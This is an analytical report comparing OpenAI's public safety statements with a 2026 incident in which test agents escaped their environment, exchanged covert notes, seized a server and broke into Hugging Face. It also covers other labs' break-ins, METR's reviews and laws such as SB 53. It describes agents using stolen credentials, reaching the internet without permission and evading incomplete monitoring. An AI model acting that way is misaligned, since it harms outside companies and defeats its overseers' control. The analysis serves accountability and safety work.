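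Changes in what a company does are harder to fake than admissions. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Those companies accepted a burden because of an inconclusive result. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. Delaying a popular model because a few testers felt that something was off would be better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than its account of failing to do so with GPT-4o.

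## What the 2026 security incidents revealed about internal testing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion "end to end", but did not identify whose it was. Later investigations gave outsiders an unusually detailed record of OpenAI's internal testing, which they can compare with the company's earlier statements.

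The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Many copies of each model ran as agents, each on its own task. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest public model, played a smaller part. The agents obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

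### What OpenAI had said about its internal testing

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that checks the work of its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. IT Brief UK reported that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of coding sessions. It had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity level. OpenAI also said the system had caught every case that employees had reported separately.

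In its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May, OpenAI wrote that "environments are continuously monitored". It also said that it had a response plan for investigating and escalating potential safety incidents.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) listed OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a positive sign because the monitoring had uncovered incidents. METR added that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade such monitoring. It also warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

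OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. It reported that in cybersecurity testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It also said that OpenAI protected its model weights with access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing network traffic.

The same card contained some useful warnings. In OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did. In one case it searched for stored login credentials and used them without permission. When the UK AI Security Institute gave it an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute.

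Two days after OpenAI published the card, agents stuck on very hard tasks used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosures had therefore described its models' tendencies fairly well, but they gave much less information about whether the company could contain the models.

### What was happening inside the company

This table compares events described in OpenAI's technical report with what the public heard at the time.

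| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time a team notices | Nothing |
| 28 May | | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal server | METR publishes its evaluation |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Nothing |
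| 5 July | Another alert reveals the takeover of the server, and OpenAI takes it offline | Nothing |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Nothing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nothing |
| 9 July | An agent breaks into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI platform | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 system card |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
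| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Nothing |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to begin stopping the tests | Nothing |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its models' role and tells Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces its role |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. By late May, agents had started leaving notes for each other on a server meant for installing software, and had used the same server to get online. A team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

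On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still let the run continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down.

OpenAI responded more seriously on 5 and 6 July. It rebuilt the server, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents reached the internet again by another route.

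The company as a whole therefore knew much more than the leaders deciding whether to resume the tests. The only evidence of what those leaders knew is OpenAI's own account, which makes them look less reckless. But the account is also unflattering, since it means neither the May observation nor the June findings reached them.

### Where the statements and the practice differed

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. The right-hand column draws on both.

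| What OpenAI said before the breach | What it said afterwards |
|---|---|
| It monitored tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| "Environments are continuously monitored" | Security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued or soon resumed |
| It investigates and escalates potential safety incidents | Some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" |
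| Limits on outgoing traffic help protect model weights | Agents reached the internet through a server that the test environment relied on |
| A judge confirms that a model solved each ExploitGym task using the intended flaw | OpenAI's internal grader did not check this |
| GPT-5.6 could not carry out attacks on hardened targets by itself | GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset |

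Few of these pairs directly contradict each other. OpenAI's March claims were about coding agents, while the breach came from a cybersecurity test. The statement about continuous monitoring was accurate in a narrow sense, because security tools monitored the research environment and raised several alerts. But a reader would probably have assumed that someone would stop a test when an alert proved real. The passage on outgoing traffic was about theft of model weights, not about a model getting out to attack someone else.

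The row on escalation comes closest to a broken promise. OpenAI said in its framework that it handled potential incidents "as appropriate" under its response plan. Staff did investigate the June alert, so OpenAI could say it followed the plan but made a poor judgement. Because the framework only summarises the plan, outsiders can't tell whether staff should have passed the alert to someone more senior.

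The two statements about grading look incompatible, but there may be an innocent explanation. The system card describes a version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks and the technical report describes one with 898, so OpenAI may have used one version for its published scores and another for the July runs. If the published scores did come from the laxer grader, they would have wrongly counted some cheating as success, which would have made GPT-5.6 look more capable than it was but not safer.

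The claim about hardened targets is harder to assess. The internal model worked out how to attack Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 agents mostly reused methods and credentials it had found. The breach therefore doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 could have done the same alone, but it shows that testing a model on its own can miss what it will do with help from a stronger one. OpenAI left the claim in the card, at least in a version with an addition dated 3 August. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to its definition of Critical cyber capability.

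OpenAI's later descriptions of its monitoring also differ from each other. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, but hadn't covered every run that used tools. In the technical report eight days later, it said it had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", a term it uses for both training and evaluation. In the accompanying summary, it said the monitors covered "many" frontier reinforcement learning runs. The three descriptions together don't show how much of the company's training was monitored before July.

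### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first notice one day after finding evidence of its role, and called the findings preliminary. It admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face and that it had reduced their safeguards for the tests. It also said the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its own security team had discovered the activity.

The second statement is true but incomplete. The alert of 19 July was about OpenAI's own network. OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face only when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, as OpenAI's notice acknowledged.

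The 21 July notice left out the internet access in May, and the server takeover and the alert in June. OpenAI may not yet have connected these events with Hugging Face, so the omission is weak evidence of concealment. But a longer update on 28 July also omitted them, after OpenAI had another week to consult its incident records.

Meanwhile, the company was under pressure to say more. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. A few days later Hugging Face published its own 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points.

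In that update, OpenAI said for the first time that the stronger model was an internal prototype, which it had since shut down. It also disclosed that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts during other tests.

OpenAI staff disclosed the agents' message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and said the activity had begun in May. OpenAI admitted on 18 August that monitoring had been incomplete, and published the technical report on 26 August. The later accounts were mostly less flattering than the first. This could be because investigators were learning more, or because OpenAI was slow to release awkward facts it already had. The June alert fits the second explanation better, because responders had linked it to ExploitGym at the time.

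Even in August, that alert was easy to miss. The alert of 27 June appears in the body of the technical report, but not in the much longer table of key events at the end or in the summary's 16-entry timeline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, didn't mention it, and wrote that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Someone who read only the summary or the news coverage would not learn that OpenAI needed to act on the alerts it had, as well as build better ones.

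The two August documents also describe the missed signals differently. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response. In the summary, it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

### What the technical report left out

Forlini noted that the 37-page report, unlike Hugging Face's, contained no code or other raw evidence. The report does quote a short note that one agent left for others in May and gives a made-up example of another message. OpenAI's summary quotes many more real messages and passages of the models' reasoning.

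The report also omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and OpenAI didn't respond when Forlini asked about them. The instructions matter because OpenAI had reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model overstepped more often when its instructions stressed persistence. After the breach, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software setup from its public products could cut attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It described the instructions it normally uses to test research models as "lightweight" and "generic". If that description fits the ExploitGym runs, the agents had much less guidance than the agents customers use.

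The report leaves out how staff made their decisions, which is a more serious omission for judging OpenAI's practices. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or what the team that noticed the internet access in May did about it. OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote down what they were doing. One agent's reasoning included the line "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident afterwards is only weak evidence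 that the monitors would catch a different one.

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, if the alert counted as severe enough.

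### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to recognise their models' attacks on other companies as they happened. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face breach to recognise the attack, and had help from Hugging Face. Anthropic found its cases only after another company's incident prompted it to look. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, so it had apparently misunderstood its own test setup.

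In the disclosure models, a company either holds evidence or doesn't. Anthropic's records contained evidence of break-ins by AI models, but nobody had recognised what it meant. The lack of reported break-ins before July 2026 was therefore weak evidence that none had happened. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents that its own searches had found.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the breach the same day it found out, and told the public the next day. But in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had promised only to consider whether the law required it to report an incident, or whether telling outsiders was otherwise "advisable". This left it free to say nothing publicly about the events of May, June and early July. It told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July, but the public didn't learn that OpenAI's models had exploited it.

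An announcement at that point might have helped others. Anthropic started its search because of what OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, so it might have started two weeks earlier if OpenAI had disclosed the server takeover then. Companies have a weak incentive to publish such near misses, since nobody outside the company has been harmed or is likely to find out. The benefit of publishing also goes mostly to other companies and their potential victims.

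### Did OpenAI know its statements were misleading?

The gap between what OpenAI said and what it did has three plausible explanations. OpenAI may have knowingly misrepresented its practices, it may not have understood them, or its policies may not have covered this kind of work.

There is little evidence of deliberate deception before the breach. The best evidence against it is that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, which it probably would not have done if it had known it was responsible. OpenAI also published the facts most damaging to it, including that its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May.

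OpenAI's later statements are more suspect. By 28 July it had good reason to know that its test environment had failed before, and it still didn't say so. The phrase "highly isolated environment" was a poor description of a system from which agents had reached the internet in both May and July, though it may have described the intended design. This looks like selective disclosure, but haste and poor internal communication could also explain it.

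Ignorance better explains the earlier statements. Whoever wrote that the company's environments were continuously monitored may not have known what the team running the tests had seen that week. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card four days after finding that agents had taken over a server, but the card's writers may have seen no connection between GPT-5.6 and an internal model. Even so, a safety disclosure is a statement by the whole company. If it reflects only what its writers know, readers can't rely on it, however honest those writers are.

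The limited scope of OpenAI's policies explains the most. The internal model was never meant for release, so it had no system card. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", but it covers internal deployment only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The breach arguably involved such a risk, though OpenAI could say that it was only testing the model and hadn't deployed it. The Preparedness Framework reserves most safeguards during development for Critical models. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets it as also requiring security controls at the High level, but with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had already taken a narrow view of its rule on misalignment safeguards for internal use.

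OpenAI could therefore run a powerful, lightly supervised model in a security test without clearly breaking most of its published rules. Its public documents covered this kind of testing less than any other use of its models, although it was the most dangerous. The safeguards OpenAI described at length for GPT-5.6 were designed for customers, and it deliberately removed some of them in ExploitGym. Removing safeguards is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but the test environment then has to contain the model by itself.

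OpenAI has since narrowed this gap. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI also wants its rewritten Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together "across training and deployment".

Staff chose to continue the test on 27 June and resume testing on 7 July after finding that agents had done things they weren't supposed to be able to do. The scope of the policies doesn't explain those decisions. Wider policies would have helped only if they also specified who must be told about such a finding and who may let a test continue. OpenAI says its revised incident plan will cover both, including who can approve a restart.

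## What outside reviewers saw when companies let them in

The public learned how OpenAI ran its internal tests because the models attacked another company, which kept its own records. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the weaknesses earlier. Accountants call this kind of check "assurance", in which an outsider examines the evidence behind a company's statements and reports whether it supports them. Assurance can catch omissions that trackers miss, because trackers mostly score what companies have published.

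### How much outside checking exists

There is little evidence from outside reviewers, and most of it concerns two companies. METR's *Updates* and the newer titles on METR's home page include ten checks from 2026 that each covered a single company, seven of Anthropic and three of OpenAI. They range from testing a model before release to reviewing a company's own risk report. Google and Meta took part only in a joint assessment, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers don't appear. Other groups, such as Apollo Research, also test models, but a test of one model reveals little about how its developer handles the others.

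METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so money is probably not its main constraint. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement of its plans, lists hiring and companies' willingness to grant access among the factors that would determine how much auditing it did.

### How Anthropic's risk reports held up

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. METR found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, and judged the redactions justified on balance. But the reviewers had to assume Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they warned that their methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

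Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. METR also based its agreement partly on evidence from outside the report, namely that the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident. In its review of an earlier version, METR (2026) noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

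Those reviews mostly assessed arguments, but in March 2026 a METR researcher, David Rein, tested safeguards directly. In an exercise proposed by a member of Anthropic's staff, Rein spent three weeks inside the company attacking some of its monitoring and security systems, many of which it had described in the Opus 4.6 report. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, and said that none severely undermined the report's major claims. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a published description of safeguards with the safeguards themselves, and the results were fairly favorable to Anthropic.

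METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section relied heavily on private evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated review anticipated, so a review can also improve a disclosure.

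### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's broadest assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered four companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made one highly robust.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Each company also shared private information about what its models could do and how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which private facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report.

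No company could veto that report. Each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments. METR had needed approval for some of its earlier evaluations, so this was an improvement. But METR also described several limits on its independence:

- A company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved private information for the report.
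- A company could remove or anonymise any private fact about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The omitted claims probably matter least. METR said they were hard to defend and of little relevance, and a careful reviewer might drop such claims even without a relationship to protect. The lack of comparisons matters more to anyone checking disclosures. METR later described the monitoring systems as "of variable quality", but a reader can't tell which company had the worst one, or whether that company had described it accurately.

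METR stands by its conclusions. It also wrote that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### How a silent exit flatters the result

Suppose ten companies join an assessment and four of them have serious weaknesses. If all ten stay, the published share with serious weaknesses is 40%. If two of the four leave before publication, the share falls to 25% (two of eight), and if all four leave, it falls to zero. The share falls without the assessor writing anything false or any company becoming safer.

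METR didn't say whether any company left its pilot. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because METR (2026) treats work on unreleased models as highly confidential and tells only the researchers directly involved which developer they are working with. A company that leaves therefore faces almost no consequences. In the disclosure models, readers think less of a silent company only if they suspect it has evidence, and here they don't know that a review took place.

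Publishing the number of companies that joined would help. If readers knew that ten companies had joined, eight had finished, and two of those eight had serious weaknesses, they could work out that between 20% and 40% of the ten had serious weaknesses. This works less well for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If five joined and four finished, people could probably guess which company had not finished, and a company that foresaw this might refuse to join.

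METR offered the silent exit partly to protect its relationships with the companies, and fewer than four might have participated without it. But the option can influence a report even if no company uses it, because the assessor knows that harsh private findings could lead a company to withdraw.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, was meant to be the only one. After the reviewers raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August.

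OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the events of May and the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had requested one of them, which asked whether the test's design contributed to the misbehaviour. The review's scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. So although the alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, it was not the reviewers' job to judge why staff had let the test continue.

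The reviewers also couldn't query the internal model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers could read what the model had written during the attack, but couldn't rerun it under different conditions to see what changed its behaviour. Anthropic ran such tests on its own models after their break-ins.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. The reviewers first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, overlapping with the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, many of the messages would have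 had no matching transcript. The reviewers concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check depends on the copy of the board being intact. OpenAI made that copy after agents had gained enough access to alter the board, though the reviewers thought tampering unlikely.

To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, the three reviewers would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. They could not do this themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

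OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future had affected some of its judgement calls.

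OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, drawing partly on this investigation. METR hadn't seen the report beforehand, and confirming OpenAI's account was out of scope, though a reader could easily assume that METR had verified it.

METR has also tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked those fixes when Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) appeared in October.

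Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its own four break-ins. According to Anthropic, METR gets eight weeks, with an option to extend, and transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Staff may share confidential information with the reviewers. While assembling records for METR, staff noticed that Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed some in which a model had internet access. The missed transcripts included the fourth break-in. METR's list of publications up to early November doesn't include the results of the investigation.

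### How these terms compare with an audit

Financial auditors and the firms that check sustainability reports work under different terms. This table compares the financial audit of a US-listed company with a voluntary check of a sustainability report.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who decides what to publish | If the reviewer leaves early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The company | Law and auditing standards | The company must publish the auditor's opinion | The company must announce it |
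| Sustainability assurance | The company | Usually the company | Usually the company | Usually no announcement |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR's donors | METR | METR, but companies can remove private facts | The company can withdraw silently |
| OpenAI investigation | METR's donors | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | METR, but OpenAI could redact private facts | Not stated |

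METR's funding is more independent than that of a financial auditor, which is paid by the companies it audits. METR accepts no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their models, and it can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees.

A listed company can replace its auditor but must have one, whereas an AI company can stop inviting reviewers altogether. METR needs continued access to do its work, so a company can put pressure on it without paying it anything. Financial auditors can also check a company's accounts against established rules, but there are no comparable rules for judging whether an AI company's monitoring is adequate.

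Sustainability assurance is the closer comparison because it is often voluntary and narrow. A company might have its electricity use checked but not its effect on rivers, and then advertise the report as independently assured. Many of these checks give only "limited assurance", which means the reviewer did less work than in an audit and noticed nothing wrong. OpenAI's "independent investigation" could similarly mislead readers into assuming that it covered the company's decisions as well as the models' behaviour.

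Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict access, since every outsider with sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to redact technical details, but a weaker reason to rule out questions about why staff continued a test.

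### Government testers and staff who speak out

Government testers don't depend on AI companies for money and can publish facts the companies haven't. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it was also acknowledging its own role in the incident.

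The US Government Accountability Office went further when it tested four chatbots covertly. The companies couldn't prepare for the tests, narrow the questions or withdraw. But the investigators saw only what the chatbots did, and couldn't learn what the companies already knew about the weaknesses. METR saw more than a thousand internal transcripts at OpenAI, but on terms that the company had helped to set.

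Employees can point reviewers to things that neither kind of tester would look for. For example, people familiar with OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI alleged that it never got close to the computing power it had been promised. A reviewer with access to the company's computing records could probably settle this in a few days. Tips from staff are therefore most useful when someone can investigate them.

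Agreements with staff can block such tips. OpenAI's exit paperwork once allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. When this came out in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company also released most former staff from the promise. Letting staff speak to a reviewer, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, reduces this problem without requiring anyone to go to the press.

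### Checking a company against its own policy

Researchers have proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own frontier safety policy. The reviewer would list the commitments in the version in force at the time and ask for evidence on each one. To check a promise to test every new model, the reviewer might compare a list of all the models the company trained with the dates of its tests. The reviewer could then publicly rate each commitment as kept, broken, or too vague to judge.

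Such a review could have resolved several of the disputes about OpenAI. A reviewer could have found out whether the company ever assigned GPT-6 Astra a risk tier for loss of control, and whether staff handled the June alert as the incident plan required. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been harder to resolve because the two sides disagreed about what the policy meant, but a reviewer could have looked at drafts and internal messages for evidence that OpenAI had always read the rule the way it claimed.

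A company can pass a compliance review by promising very little, which is the main weakness of these reviews. If customers and regulators look only at the verdicts, the reviews could encourage vaguer policies. Publishing how many commitments were too vague to judge would reduce that incentive, and so would a separate assessment of the risk itself, like METR's.

In 2025 METR suggested that the US government prepare to require external oversight of safety plans above a certain scale, if necessary. For now, AI companies mostly set the terms of external oversight, including for the safety auditors they agreed in December 2026 to hire. An auditor that a company could quietly dismiss, or that could examine only released models, would have had little chance of exposing the problems at OpenAI that summer.

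## What happens when a safety disclosure can be enforced in law

METR can examine only what an AI company agrees to show it. An attorney general can demand documents whether or not the company agrees, but needs a law that the company may have broken. A company's safety statements can come under such a law in three main ways:

- A statute can require companies to publish safety rules and follow them, as California's SB 53 does.
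- Laws against deceiving the public cover statements that a company chose to make. Nobody forces a company to describe its monitoring, but if the description misleads people, an attorney general can sue.
- A regulator can negotiate a promise. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secured concessions that included prioritising safety, according to California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

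### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must do five things:

- Publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally.
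- Follow that framework.
- Publish a report on each new model no later than the day of release. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report.
- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.
- Report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

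Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

SB 53 would settle some older disputes about late reports. Google said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, but under the law, making a model available for others to use counts as deploying it, whatever the company calls the release. The law makes an exception for sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, and a company might argue that a public beta qualifies.

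SB 53 regulates the content of a framework much less strictly. A company must describe its thresholds, but can set them as high as it likes. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a rule, release a model, and explain the change a few weeks later.

The ban on misleading statements doesn't cover statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception could matter for a claim like OpenAI's that its environments were "continuously monitored". If the people who wrote the claim didn't know what the testing team had seen, they acted in good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish it without asking that team.

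By default, companies must send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, but these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this exemption among the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They also added the good-faith exception, dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

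### The EU, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law and allows much larger fines. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

The code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to developers that don't sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

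Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for responding to its requests with incomplete or misleading information. The public may see less than the regulator, because the code requires companies only to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

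New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American think tank AEI.

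Congress could override some of these rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a comprehensive federal bill was still pending when California sued OpenAI in November.

### Why the Hugging Face breach probably wasn't reportable

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the breach fits poorly with SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

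| What SB 53 counts | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury | No, there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Probably not, since the law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, there were no reported injuries |
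| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth definition excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, but KQED reported that the models weren't told to escape, so California could argue that the escape was outside the test's purpose. OpenAI could reply that its agents exploited software flaws and used stolen credentials, which isn't the same as deceiving the company. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether any of the three state laws required a report.

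*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, sees that as a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The committee's list of changes helps to explain the gap, since it shows that lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, which removed many near misses.

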